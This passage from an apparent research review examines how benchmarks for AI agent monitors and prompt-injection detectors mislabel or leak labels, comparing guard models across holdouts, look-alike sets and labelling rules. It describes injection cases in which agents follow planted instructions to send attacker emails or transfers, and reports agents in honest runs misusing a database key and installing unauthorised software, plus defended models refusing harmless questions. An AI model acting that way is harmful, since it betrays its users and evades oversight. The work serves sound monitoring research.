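When a whole domain was held out, the lookup's F1 fell to .495. The breakdown shows that almost nothing it had learned helped in a new domain.

| Steps in the held-out domain | Number | Unsafe | Flagged | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool name also occurs in the training domains | 211 | 143 | 201 | .797 | .508 |
| Tool name is new | 1,009 | 209 | 0 | .000 | .500 |
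| All steps | 1,220 | 352 | 201 | .495 | .658 |

When a tool does not appear in its training data, the lookup predicts the most common training label, "safe", so it misses all 209 unsafe steps that use such tools. It flags nearly every step that uses a familiar tool. Its F1 on those steps is high, at .797, only because two thirds of them are unsafe, and its balanced accuracy on them is at chance. The overall balanced accuracy of .658 comes from the difference between the two groups, since familiar tools, which several domains share, are unsafe far more often than the rest.

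Much of this collapse occurs because a lookup only recognizes exact tool names. A language model that has learned to flag a tool called "send_money" could generalize to "send_email", which a lookup cannot do. The holdout therefore shows that the link between tool names and labels is specific to each domain, but not how much a trained monitor's score would drop.

In AgentHarm-Traj's strict mode, a step's label depends only on which file it comes from. Mou and colleagues labelled every step of a benign request safe. For a malicious request, they labelled calls to harmful tools unsafe and all other calls controversial, reasoning that even a web search may help the user do harm. Strict mode counts controversial steps as unsafe, so all 525 steps from the harmful file are unsafe and all 206 from the benign file are safe. A monitor can therefore get every label right by judging whether the request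 is malicious and ignoring the steps. That is a reasonable thing to test, but it is easier than deciding which action in an episode does the damage. Duplicated step numbers also appear in 57 of the 72 malicious interactions and none of the 125 benign ones, though a monitor does not normally see those numbers or the file name.

The monitor does receive the names of tools, which matter most in ASB-Traj, the largest part of the same benchmark with 5,237 steps. The source of ASB-Traj, Agent Security Bench, has 400 attack tools and 20 normal ones. Mou and colleagues labelled a step safe if it calls a normal tool, and unsafe or controversial if it calls an attack tool. If they applied this rule throughout, a monitor could reproduce every strict-mode label from a list of the 20 normal tools. Often it would not even need the list, since about half of the attack tools have openly malicious names or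 descriptions. One is called DestructiveMaintenance and is described as working "without detection". Few attackers would describe a tool that way, so a high score on these steps is weak evidence that a monitor can detect attacks through tools with innocent names.

### Do monitors use these cues?

Demirkiran and Ernstberger warn that a property that predicts the labels is "a hypothesis, not evidence that a guard relies on it". Some predictive properties are also legitimate evidence. For example, a monitor should consider whether a request is malicious if the policy forbids helping with malicious requests.

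There is some evidence that monitors do more than follow the cues. The LinuxArena sample includes suspicion scores from a monitor built on Claude Opus 4.6. Demirkiran and Ernstberger sorted 70 attacks and 200 honest runs into four groups by command length and measured how well the monitor's scores separated attacks from honest runs within each group. The monitor's AUC averaged .896, compared with .607 for length. A monitor that only tracked length would have scored about the same as length. The monitor could still be using another cue, such as the number of actions, which predicts the labels in these episodes even better than length does.

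AgentHarm-Traj contains 16 groups of steps in which the tool and its arguments are identical but the labels differ. TS-Guard gave the unsafe steps a higher average score in 11 of the groups and the same score in the other five. The overall averages were .92 for unsafe steps and .41 for safe ones. So TS-Guard also uses the context around the call, though this comparison does not show which part.

The scores on ASB-Traj also suggest that monitors don't automatically exploit whatever is predictable. Tool identity determines the labels there, yet the seven other monitors that Mou and colleagues tested had F1 scores between 13.6% and 63.0%, while TS-Guard scored 94.8%. Unlike the others, TS-Guard had been trained on episodes from three of Agent Security Bench's ten application areas, and the test episodes came from the remaining seven. Its score doesn't show whether it learned to read tool descriptions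 carefully, which would be useful anywhere, or learned how the makers of one benchmark describe their attack tools.

The main problem with predictable labels is that someone who sees only a high score can't tell whether the monitor earned it by judging safety or by relying on a cue. This is true even if no monitor relies on the cue.

### Leaving out a whole source

Only a test on data from another source can reveal a pattern that runs through an entire benchmark. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much the source of the test data matters for classifiers that separate malicious prompts from harmless ones, a simpler task than monitoring an agent. The classifiers take as input a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. Fomin trained them on 18 datasets. Six of these contain only malicious prompts, and five contain only harmless ones,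 such as a collection of Enron emails. The AUC was .996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, but .912 when the tested dataset was left out of training.

Recognizing which dataset a prompt comes from would explain much of the higher figure. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's dataset with 96.6% accuracy, and eleven of the datasets contain only one class, so identifying the dataset also gives the label. But the weighted gap between the two kinds of test was still 12.5 percentage points on five datasets that contain both classes, so single-class datasets don't explain all of it. Fomin also tried several standard remedies, including balancing the classes and giving some examples more weight, but none closed the gap. Part of the fall in AUC may come from the calculation itself, which pools scores from many separately trained classifiers as if they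 shared a scale.

Jiao and Anderson ran a similar test on agent episodes with a linear probe, which converts a weighted sum of a language model's internal activations into a probability that the episode is unsafe. They first trained the probe on portions of six benchmarks and tested it on the remaining episodes. Then they left each benchmark out of training in turn and tested the probe on all of that benchmark's episodes. The table gives macro-F1 in percent. AgentDoG serves as a control because they did not retrain it, so its scores can change only with the choice of test episodes.

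| Benchmark | Probe, benchmark in training | Probe, benchmark left out | AgentDoG on the same two sets of test episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | 95.0 | 85.4 | 92.7 and 91.7 |
| TraceSafe | 77.5 | 41.7 | 44.7 and 43.3 |
| ATBench | 93.5 | 59.8 | 63.3 and 61.3 |
| ASSEBench | 85.2 | 73.5 | 81.4 and 79.4 |
| OpenAgentSafety | 67.9 | 56.2 | 43.3 and 49.3 |
| AgentDojo | 65.1 | 58.8 | 48.2 and 41.5 |
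| Mean | 80.7 | 62.6 | 62.3 and 61.1 |

The probe's mean falls by 18 points and AgentDoG's by about one, so the change of test episodes explains very little of the probe's drop. A shortage of training data doesn't explain it either, since the probe trained on more episodes in the second test (about 7,900 on average, against 5,700). The true drop may be larger, because some episodes occur in more than one benchmark, and the training data may still have included a few copies of episodes from the benchmark that was left out.

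Shortcuts may not explain all of the 18 points, because the benchmarks also differ in what they label unsafe. Jiao and Anderson point out that each has its own safety policy. The clearest case is TraceSafe, where the problem in 630 of the 1,080 unsafe episodes is a mismatch between the agent's call and the tool's declared interface. In one, the agent passes a user's password to a login tool whose two fields are named only "u" and "p" and have no descriptions. TraceSafe labels this unsafe because the interface doesn't show which field is public and which is secret. Among the other benchmarks that label their hazards, only ATBench has categories of this sort, with 36 and 38 episodes. A probe trained on other benchmarks would therefore be unlikely to flag such a call, and many developers wouldn't consider the call unsafe.

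The choice of threshold also affects the score. On TraceSafe, random guessing would get a macro-F1 of about 50, so the probe's 41.7 is worse than chance. A monitor can do this badly even if it ranks episodes fairly well, when nearly all its scores on an unfamiliar benchmark fall on one side of the threshold. Jiao and Anderson show this with another guard model, Qwen3Guard. Its macro-F1 on TraceSafe rose from 34.7 to 64.9 when they changed only the threshold, choosing one to suit the benchmark. The threshold could also explain some of the probe's drop in performance.

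These explanations work less well for ATBench. Most of its hazards, including prompt injection, unauthorised actions and privacy leaks, also occur in the other benchmarks. Yet the probe scores 93.5 with 800 ATBench episodes in its training data, and 59.8 with 8,487 episodes from the other five benchmarks and none from ATBench. Such a large gap on familiar hazards suggests that ATBench's synthetic episodes contain distinctive patterns that give the labels away. However, AgentDoG was trained on data from the same pipeline and scored only 63.3, so exposure to the pipeline's general style is not enough for a high score.

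Both causes probably contribute, in proportions that differ by benchmark and cannot be determined from these numbers. Relabeling two benchmarks under a single policy and repeating the holdout would help separate them, because any remaining drop could not come from a disagreement over labels. Until someone does this, the holdout score is the better guide to how a monitor will do on unfamiliar episodes, whatever caused the drop, but it does not measure what share of the monitor's ability is real. The probe's 85.4 on R-Judge suggests that much of what it learned does carry over.

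### Screening the safe class

An agent in an honest run has no harmful goal, but it can still do something harmful. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, therefore scored each of the 550 safe coding-agent runs for suspicious behaviour. The 12 runs that scored 7 or more were replaced with new runs that passed the same check. In nine of the 12 replaced runs, the agent had read a sensitive database key and then built it into its work or used it unnecessarily. In the other three, it had installed software from unauthorised addresses.

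By most definitions, it was right to remove these runs. They resemble the overeager behaviour that a monitor ought to catch, and a benchmark that labelled them safe would penalise the monitors that caught them. But a model can also flag runs that are correctly labelled safe, so screening tends to remove safe runs that merely look bad. Monitors are most likely to raise false alarms on those runs.

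The effect of this screening depends on the monitor. After the screening, Kimi K3 flagged 13 of 547 safe runs, a false-alarm rate of 2.4%, and GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 173 of 549, or 31.5%. Suppose that each monitor would have flagged all 12 discarded runs and that it flagged none of their replacements. Without the screening, Kimi K3's rate would then have been 4.6% and Luna's 33.7%. So removing 2% of the safe class can nearly halve the measured false-alarm rate of a monitor that rarely raises false alarms, but it barely changes the rate of one that often does.

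Luna flagged nearly a third of the runs that Sol had passed, even though both models belong to the GPT-5.6 family. Screening with one model therefore doesn't necessarily make the safe class easy for related models.

A thorough screen can also create a new shortcut. Gururangan and colleagues considered deleting the examples whose wording revealed their labels, but found that this can introduce new cues. If every false sentence containing the word "no" is removed, the word becomes a sign that a sentence is not false. Similarly, if a screen removed every safe run in which the agent handles a database key, handling a key would become a reliable sign of an unsafe run, even though plenty of legitimate work requires it. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing such features across the labels instead of eliminating them. For a safe class, that means replacing a discarded run with one in which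 the agent uses the key because the task calls for it. Builders could also publish the discarded runs separately, with the reason for each decision, so that readers who disagree can put them back and recalculate the scores.

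## Safe episodes that contain attack text

Some builders deliberately put suspicious-looking material in the safe class instead of screening it out. They keep runs in which the agent faced an attack and resisted it, or they write harmless text that resembles an attack. In the invoice case, the harmless text might be a genuine invoice that says "please disregard our previous invoice". Both kinds of example make it harder for a monitor to score well by searching for suspicious words. But the safe label on a resisted attack is correct only if the monitor's job is to judge what the agent did.

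### Finding an attack or finding an unsafe act

Developers may want a monitor to find attacks or to find harmful acts by the agent, and the correct label for some episodes depends on which they want.

| What happens in the episode | Is there an attack? | Does the agent act unsafely? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent obeys a planted instruction | Yes | Yes |
| The agent ignores a planted instruction | Yes | No |
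| The agent refuses a malicious request from the user | Yes | No |
| The agent reads harmless text that resembles an attack | No | No |
| The agent makes a payment nobody authorised | No | Yes |

A good detector of injected text classifies the first column correctly except for malicious requests, which it misses because they arrive in the user's own message. In the second column, it raises a false alarm every time the agent ignores an injection, and it misses the unauthorised payment.

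*AgentDoG* (2026), the paper on the guard model of that name, describes unsafe episodes along three separate dimensions: the source of the risk, the way the agent fails, and the resulting harm. Prompt injection and malicious requests are sources, and acting without the user's confirmation is a failure. An episode in which the agent ignores an injection has a source but no failure. The guard model's task is to find unsafe behaviour at any point in the episode, so the correct label for this one is "safe".

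Monitors can rank differently depending on whether they are scored on judging the agent's actions or on finding attacks. On the AgentDojo-Traj steps, where the published labels concern the agent's next action, TS-Guard has a balanced accuracy of 0.911 and a search for the INFORMATION tag has 0.815. If the task were instead to find attacks, and all 673 steps with the tag in their history counted as positive, the search would have a balanced accuracy of 1. TS-Guard's would fall to about 0.73 with the same decisions, because it flags only about 346 of those steps. Mou and colleagues trained it to judge actions and wanted it to pass steps in which the agent ignores an injection. Claude Haiku 4.5, which raised many false alarms on tagged safe steps, would score about 0.94 at finding attacks if it caught all the unsafe steps.

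The difference between detecting attempted attacks and detecting successful ones is even larger in data from human attackers. Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, analysed about 462,000 submissions to LLMail-Inject, a public challenge in which contestants wrote emails to hijack an email assistant. The assistant's defences caught about half of the submissions, and another 47% got past them without causing a tool call. Only 0.72% achieved everything the attacker wanted. A detector that flagged every submission would do well at finding attempted attacks, but more than 99% of its flags would be false alarms if it were meant to find only successful ones.

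Hashmi and colleagues also trained simple text classifiers for both jobs. One recognised attack emails with an F1 of 0.995, although its test included only about 200 non-attack emails. Another predicted full success with an F1 of 0.167, which fell to zero when they trained it on the first phase of the challenge and tested it on the second. Successes are rare, which keeps F1 low. More fundamentally, whether an attack works depends on what the assistant does after reading the email, and the email's text does not contain that.

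### Ignored injections and refused requests

An agent can resist an attack by ignoring an injection or by refusing a malicious request. An agent that ignores an injection usually goes on to finish the user's task, so the episode contains many ordinary tool calls, whereas one that refuses a request may make no tool calls. A benchmark whose examples are single tool calls, such as AgentHarm-Traj, contains no immediate refusals because they have no step to label.

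The effect of attack text also depends on what the monitor reads. Claude Code's monitor never reads tool outputs, so it cannot distinguish an episode in which the agent ignored an injection from an ordinary task. It does read the user's messages, so it would see a malicious request even if the agent refused.

A monitor can flag a safe reply because the request was unsafe. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, measured this in guard models for chatbots. They paired each of 250 safe replies with a safe request and then with an unsafe one, and had the models judge the reply. With the unsafe request, the share of replies flagged rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard, 21 for Llama Guard 3 and 6 for LLaDA-Guard, which Lek and colleagues built.

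NemoGuard rose by only 0.4 points and ShieldGemma didn't change. Both use one prompt template for judging requests and another for judging replies. ShieldGemma's result is weak evidence, since two of its three sizes flag so little that their F1 was below 30% on two of the reply benchmarks. NemoGuard had an F1 of 92% on one of those benchmarks, so it was catching bad replies while ignoring the request. This suggests that much of the confusion comes from not telling the model which text to judge. An agent monitor could make the same mistake with refusals, though this experiment didn't test one.

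### R-Judge

R-Judge shows how much resisted attacks can raise a monitor's false-alarm rate. Of its 569 records, 414 come from InjecAgent, an earlier collection of prompt injections. The other 155 cover accidents, in which the agent might do harm without an attacker. Yuan and colleagues took these from two other projects or wrote them by hand. They labelled records by outcome, so a safe record is one where the agent might have caused harm but did not. They left out jailbreaks and other direct attacks by the user, so the resisted attacks in R-Judge are injections that the agent ignored. They made some safe records by replacing a risky action, and all of these are in the accident group.

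The published recall and specificity for each group fit only one set of class sizes: 200 unsafe and 214 safe attack records, and 100 unsafe and 55 safe accident records. The counts below follow from those sizes.

| Monitor and records | Unsafe records flagged | Safe records flagged | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, attacks | 183 of 200 | 124 of 214 | 42.06% |
| GPT-4o, accidents | 72 of 100 | 6 of 55 | 89.09% |
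| Llama-2-7b, attacks | 183 of 200 | 198 of 214 | 7.48% |
| Llama-2-7b, accidents | 18 of 100 | 49 of 55 | 10.91% |

GPT-4o, the best of the 11 models in Yuan and colleagues' main 2024 comparison, flagged more than half of the records in which the agent had resisted an injection, but only about a tenth of the safe accident records. Llama-2-7b matched GPT-4o's recall of 91.5% on the unsafe attack records, but it did so by flagging nearly everything. Its balanced accuracy on the attack records was 0.495, slightly below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

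The attack text probably explains part of GPT-4o's drop in specificity. GPT-4o flagged 74% of all attack records and 50% of all accident records, and its recall was also higher on the attacks. This pattern is expected if an injection makes the monitor more likely to flag a record. But the two groups also have different authors and tasks, and some of the safe accident records contain an action that annotators chose because it was safe, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the attack text.

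The monitor's prompt also affected the result. With a basic prompt to analyse whether the agent's actions were safe, GPT-4o had a false-alarm rate of 48% on all safe records. When Yuan and colleagues added a list of risk types to look for, the rate rose to 70%. When they instead added two worked examples, it fell to 33%, but recall also fell, from 85% to 77%. One of the examples showed an agent declining to delete a system's root directory and was labelled "safe", which showed the model how to classify a record in which the agent resists a danger. F1 changed much less, from 74.5% with the basic prompt to 71.2% with the list and 74.2% with the examples.

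Yuan and colleagues ranked models by F1, which penalizes false alarms only lightly on this dataset. A monitor that flagged all 569 records would have an F1 of 69.0%, higher than every model in their main comparison except GPT-4o.

A monitor's false-alarm rate also depends on the mix of safe episodes. Resisted attacks make up 80% of R-Judge's safe class. If they made up 20% and accidents made up the other 80%, GPT-4o's overall false-alarm rate would be 20% instead of 48%.

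In Jiao and Anderson's 2026 tests, AgentDoG had a macro-F1 of 91.7% on R-Judge, while GPT-4o's 2024 counts give 68%. AgentDoG's score covers attacks and accidents together, but it still limits the number of false alarms. With R-Judge's class sizes, a monitor with that score can have flagged at most about 46 safe records. Even if all of them were resisted attacks, its specificity on the attack records would be at least 78%. So R-Judge's resisted attacks were hard for the general-purpose models of 2024, but a guard model trained on agent episodes can classify most of them correctly.

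### Safe classes in AgentDojo data, ATBench and ASSEBench

Datasets made from AgentDojo runs treat ignoring an injection as safe, but Jiao and Anderson label the whole run, while Mou and colleagues label each tool call. When each call has its own label, a run in which the agent eventually obeys the injection can also supply safe examples with attack text in their history. If the agent reads the planted text, opens one more file for the user and then sends the attacker's email, opening the file is labeled safe and sending the email is labeled unsafe.

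ATBench has 503 safe and 497 unsafe episodes. In the safe versions, Li and colleagues removed the risk or had the agent resist or handle it. The safe version of an episode with a malicious request could therefore contain a harmless request instead, or show the agent refusing the malicious one. Five reviewers checked the whole benchmark and changed only five of the 1,000 safe or unsafe labels.

Li and colleagues report precision and recall, from which the false-alarm rate follows:

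false alarms = hits × (1 − precision) / precision

GPT-5.4's recall of 87.1% means it caught 433 unsafe episodes. Given its precision of 68.5%, it also wrongly flagged 199 safe episodes, or 40% of all the safe ones.

| Monitor | Unsafe episodes flagged | Safe episodes flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87% | 40% | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 23% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71% | 18% | 74.9% |
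| AgentDoG (4B version) | 89% | 61% | 71.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 99% | 61.9% |

GPT-5.4 has the highest F1 but raises more than twice as many false alarms as Gemini 3 Flash. AgentDoG's 61% false-alarm rate is surprising because its macro-F1 on R-Judge implies a rate of at most 17% there, though the two tests may have used different versions of the model. Resisted attacks could explain the difference, but so could episode length, since ATBench's episodes average nearly 4,000 tokens (word fragments) and R-Judge's average fewer than 500.

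Li and colleagues recorded the source of the risk, the failure and the harm for unsafe episodes, but labelled safe ones only "safe". To find the false-alarm rate on resisted attacks alone, a reader would have to sort the 503 safe episodes by hand. An extra label on each safe episode, stating whether the risk was absent, resisted or handled, would let readers calculate that rate without sorting them.

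*AgentAuditor* introduces the benchmark ASSEBench, which has 1,476 safety records and 817 security records. *AgentDoG* uses "security" for work on adversaries and "safety" for work on harmful outcomes, and by those definitions resisted attacks are more likely to appear in the security part. A refusal should count as safe under *AgentAuditor*'s rule about clear intent, because an agent that refuses a malicious request shows no intent to do harm. Ambiguous records have both a strict and a lenient label.

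### How NotInject's sentences came about

Harmless look-alikes contain no attack and no unsafe act, so a monitor should not flag them whether its job is to detect attacks or unsafe acts. The best-known set is NotInject, which *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) introduced to test prompt-injection detectors, small classifiers that read a single piece of text rather than a whole episode. An agent monitor that reads tool outputs has to handle the same sort of text.

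Li and Liu began by looking for words that are typical of attacks. They took a collection of injections and a collection of ordinary requests, and in each one they ranked the words from most to least frequent. For each word w they computed

Δr(w) = R_b(w) − R_m(w)

where R_b is the word's rank in the ordinary requests and R_m its rank in the attacks. Take an invented example in which "ignore" is the 40th most common word in the attacks and the 3,000th in the ordinary requests. Its difference is 2,960, which makes it a candidate. A word such as "the" is near the top of both lists and gets a difference close to zero.

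Counting also picks up words that are more common in attacks only by chance. Li and Liu therefore used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to check whether each candidate was especially frequent in attacks. Three people with security expertise then scored the remaining words, and Li and Liu kept those with an average score above 3. They used 113 of these trigger words.

GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 sentences, 113 with one trigger word, 113 with two and 113 with three. The model checked its sentences for anything that could work as an injection, and people then reviewed all of them. The sentences are everyday text on subjects such as programming, daily life and fiction, in several languages.

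In 2024, Li and Liu tested four open-source detectors on NotInject, which contains only harmless sentences. All four flagged more than 40% of the sentences, so their accuracy was below 60%. Li and Liu compare this with the 50% expected from random guessing, but a detector that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 100%. Two other products, LakeraGuard and Llama Guard 3, did much better on NotInject but worse at catching attacks. Li and Liu therefore report accuracy on attacks, ordinary text and NotInject separately.

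### Do trigger words cause the false alarms?

Lek and colleagues ran recent guard models on NotInject and counted false alarms by the number of trigger words. Each column has 113 sentences.

| Guard model | One trigger word | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 2 (1.77%) | 6 (5.31%) | 12 (10.62%) |
| Qwen3Guard | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| WildGuard | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
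| NemoGuard | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ShieldGemma | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only Granite's increase is too large to attribute to chance. The others depend on four flags or fewer. All of these models raise far fewer false alarms than the 2024 detectors, but they are mainly meant to detect many kinds of harmful content, such as violence or hate speech. A model that never flags prompt injection would also score zero here, so the zeros need to be compared with the same model's recall on injections.

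GPT-4o-mini wrote each of the sentences with three trigger words from scratch, so they also differ from the others in ways besides the number of trigger words. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) made a better comparison in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* by running five detectors on the 113 sentences with three trigger words, first as written and then with the trigger words removed. The table also gives the rates on about 4,000 ordinary harmless prompts from other sources.

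| Detector | Ordinary prompts flagged | Sentences with trigger words flagged | Same sentences without the words flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The trigger words account for 30 of the 40 points between ordinary prompts and NotInject for ProtectAIv2, but only 11 of 49 for LakeraGuard. Most of LakeraGuard's gap comes from something else about the sentences, such as their topics or the style of the model that wrote them. Removing a word can also leave an odd sentence, which might itself cause flags. The paper's headline claim that a single trigger word raises false refusals by up to 50% appears to come from comparing the first two columns, where the prompts differ and each prompt in the second set has three trigger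 words. When the sentences are otherwise the same, the trigger words account for at most 30 points.

Hashmi and colleagues manually sorted a sample of their own detector's false alarms on NotInject. Trigger words with more than one meaning explained 20% of them. Harmless technical instructions made up 30%, discussions of security or computer platforms 26%, and creative writing or role-play 16%. This fits with the removal test, since a detector can flag a whole style of writing as an attack, and then removing the suspicious words does not help much.

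The rate of false alarms also depends on the setting. *CAPTURE* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) put NotInject's trigger words into harmless requests to six kinds of assistant. ProtectAIv2 flagged 27% of the requests to a coding assistant and 82% of those to a travel assistant. GPT-4o flagged between 3% and 13%, but it had also written the requests, which gave it an advantage. The result for Li and Liu's own detector looks doubtful, because in five of the six settings it flagged at least 98% of the harmless requests and missed at least 98% of the attacks. Reversing its answers would make it almost perfect in those settings, so the two labels were probably swapped in the scoring.

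### PIDS-Bench

Most look-alikes are produced by a set formula, and a detector can learn to recognize the formula. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, September 2026) tested this with 1,472 hard harmless prompts from two sources. Shire and Kim wrote 600 of them to guidelines, in eight families of 75, such as security education, guardrail design and role-play. The other 872 come from three public collections of conversations and instructions. Shire and Kim chose these by topic, such as security or system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model), and not by whether a detector had flagged them.

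To check the labels before relying on them, one author reread 200 of the prompts and found three that were not clearly harmless. A second reader, who had not seen the first reader's labels or any detector's output, disagreed on only one prompt. Mislabelled attacks could therefore explain a false-alarm rate of one or two percent, but not the detectors' much higher rates.

The best of the trained detectors, a fine-tuned DeBERTa model, had an F1 of 0.988 on ordinary test data and flagged 1.2% of the harmless text there. It flagged 31% of the harmless look-alike prompts from public collections and 48% of those written to guidelines. A much simpler word-counting classifier showed the opposite pattern, flagging 46% and 33%, so neither kind of look-alike is harder for every detector. A hand-written list of suspicious phrases caught only 3.5% of the attacks in the ordinary test data but flagged 23%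 of the look-alikes, so those phrases were more common in harmless text about attacks than in the attacks themselves.

Changing the threshold did not solve the false-alarm problem. In one training run of the DeBERTa model, about 32% of the hard prompts had an attack score of 0.9 or more, far from the decision boundary. None of the three detectors that Shire and Kim trained had a threshold that kept F1 at 0.95 and limited false alarms on the public prompts to 10%. The lowest average false-alarm rate at that F1 was 23%.

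They then added 419 look-alikes to the training data. These were written the same way as their own 600 and included none of the test prompts.

| Detector | Written look-alikes flagged, before and after | Public look-alikes flagged, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 48.1% and 0.1% | 31.4% and 31.0% |
| DistilBERT | 48.4% and 1.2% | 46.1% and 39.0% |

The training almost eliminated false alarms on the written look-alikes but hardly changed them on the public ones. Using fewer of the 419 examples made no consistent difference on the public prompts, so adding more examples of the same kind would probably not help. Training on look-alikes from public collections might work better, but Shire and Kim did not test it.

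This result affects how to interpret other reported successes. When Hashmi and colleagues added NotInject sentences to their training data, false alarms on other NotInject sentences fell from 65.2% to 0.6%. The same thing happened with the written look-alikes, and it does not show how the detector would treat a real email about security. Li and Liu did not train on NotInject. They tested their detector on each token in its vocabulary separately, noted which ones it classified as attacks, and trained it further on 1,000 harmless texts containing those tokens. But GPT-4o-mini wrote those texts too, using the same kind of prompt as for NotInject, and this shared origin may partly explain the detector's 87% accuracy on NotInject.

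### Position and topic

Li, Yu and colleagues also looked at language models trained to resist injections. These models refuse or ignore an injected instruction instead of labelling it, so they are not monitors. But the attacks in their training data look alike, a flaw shared by many monitors' training data. For example, the malicious instruction tends to come late in the prompt.

To isolate the effect of position, the researchers put two harmless exam questions into one prompt and counted how often the model refused each. They tested Llama 3 and Mistral with no added defence and with each of two defences, StruQ and SecAlign. These are the refusal rates for questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

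| Model | First question refused | Second question refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, no defence | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral, no defence | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

The defended models still answered the first question, so they had not become more cautious about everything. In another test with five questions in a row, Mistral with StruQ became less likely to answer each successive question.

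These refusals may not all be errors. StruQ separates instructions from data in the prompt and trains the model to follow only the instruction part. If the second question arrived in the data part, the model should ignore it, just as an agent should ignore a harmless but unrequested instruction in a web page. The refusals are clearly mistakes only where the user asked both questions. An agent monitor with the same bias would be more likely to flag late steps in an episode, and a benchmark could not reveal this if all its attacks came late and all its safe episodes were short.

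The evidence on topic is weaker. In the same paper, defended models lost accuracy on exam questions, whose subjects are absent from the defences' training data. For Llama 3 with StruQ, the average over three exams fell from 31.6% to 12.8%. But the paper had no comparison group of harmless questions on familiar topics, so the defence training could have made the model worse at everything. The defended models also wrote much shorter answers, which fits that explanation. Because the exams measured accuracy rather than refusals, they provide little evidence about false alarms.

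### Stress tests and everyday rates

The builders of these sets collected the hardest harmless text they could find, so high false-alarm rates on it are expected. Those rates don't predict how often a detector will interrupt ordinary users, as Shire and Kim themselves point out. A prediction would also require knowing what share of an application's traffic resembles the hard prompts.

That share strongly affects the overall false-alarm rate. The DeBERTa detector has a false-alarm rate of 1.2% on ordinary text and 31% on look-alikes from public collections. By the mixture formula, if one harmless prompt in a hundred is a look-alike, the overall rate is 1.5%, and most developers would not notice the increase from 1.2%. If half are look-alikes, as might happen in a tool for security staff, the overall rate is 16%.

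Even the 31% depends on how many prompts came from each source. The detector flagged 37% of the prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, 18% of those from OpenAssistant and 5% of those from Dolly. LMSYS supplied three quarters of the 872 prompts. With equal numbers from each source, the rate would have been 20%. A developer whose users write like those in LMSYS should expect a rate closer to 37% on this kind of prompt, but would have to sample their own traffic to find out how common such prompts are.

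## Near-misses and borderline episodes

Flagging a harmless email about security is a mistake under any sensible policy, but two people can agree on everything an agent did in a near-miss and still disagree about the label. A detector that flags the near-miss is then correct under one benchmark builder's rules and raises a false alarm under another's.

### Outcome, intent and action

A benchmark builder can label episodes by outcome, intent or action. Under outcome labels, an episode is unsafe if harm resulted. Under intent labels, it is unsafe if the record shows the agent working towards something harmful, whether or not it succeeded. Under action labels, it is unsafe if the agent took a step it had no permission to take. A completed theft is unsafe and an honest review is safe under all three rules, but the label for most versions of the invoice case in between depends on the rule.

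| What the agent does | By outcome | By intent | By action |
|---|---|---|---|
| It obeys a planted line, fills in a transfer to the attacker and stops before sending it | Safe | Unsafe | Depends on whether drafting needs permission |
| It tries to send the transfer but gets the tool's input format wrong | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| It sends the transfer and the bank declines it | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
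| It looks up payment dates for an employee who has forged the invoice | Safe so far | Unsafe | Safe |
| It copies bank details to a temporary file, with permission, and never deletes the file | Unsafe if exposure counts as harm | Safe | Safe |

The badly formatted call and the declined transfer get the same labels, but they failed for different reasons. A more skilled agent would have got the format right, while the bank decided whether the transfer went through. Outcome labels are also awkward for a monitor that judges a call before it runs, since the monitor would have to predict whether the bank will decline.

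Both cases are unsafe under the rule about clear intent in *AgentAuditor*, but would be safe under Yuan and colleagues' outcome labels in R-Judge. The agent that stops before sending is hard to label even by intent, because it may have noticed the fraud or run out of steps, and the record may not show which.

### Failed attempts in the safe class

Jiao and Anderson label an AgentDojo run unsafe only if the agent completed the planted task. Runs in which the agent tried to follow the injection but failed are therefore labeled safe, as are runs in which it ignored the injection. If a monitor flags a failed attempt, the flag counts as a false alarm.

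Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent reads an injection in each of 100 runs, starts to obey it in 40 and succeeds in 10. A monitor flags all 40 attempts and nothing else. Under intent labels it is perfect. Under outcome labels it has 30 false alarms on 90 safe runs, a rate of 33%. In general, with n runs, a attempts and s successes, this monitor's false-alarm rate is

F = (a − s)/(n − s)

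The false-alarm rate depends on the agent's skill as well as on the monitor. If a better agent succeeded in 30 of its 40 attempts, the same monitor's rate would fall to 10/70, or 14%, even though it flagged the same behaviour. A second monitor that flagged only the successes would score perfectly under outcome labels, but under intent labels its recall on the less skilled agent would be 25%.

WASP, a prompt-injection benchmark for web agents, counts partial progress by the attacker separately from completed attacks, as Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety, or Just Capability?*. Readers can therefore classify the partial attacks as safe or unsafe and recalculate the scores.

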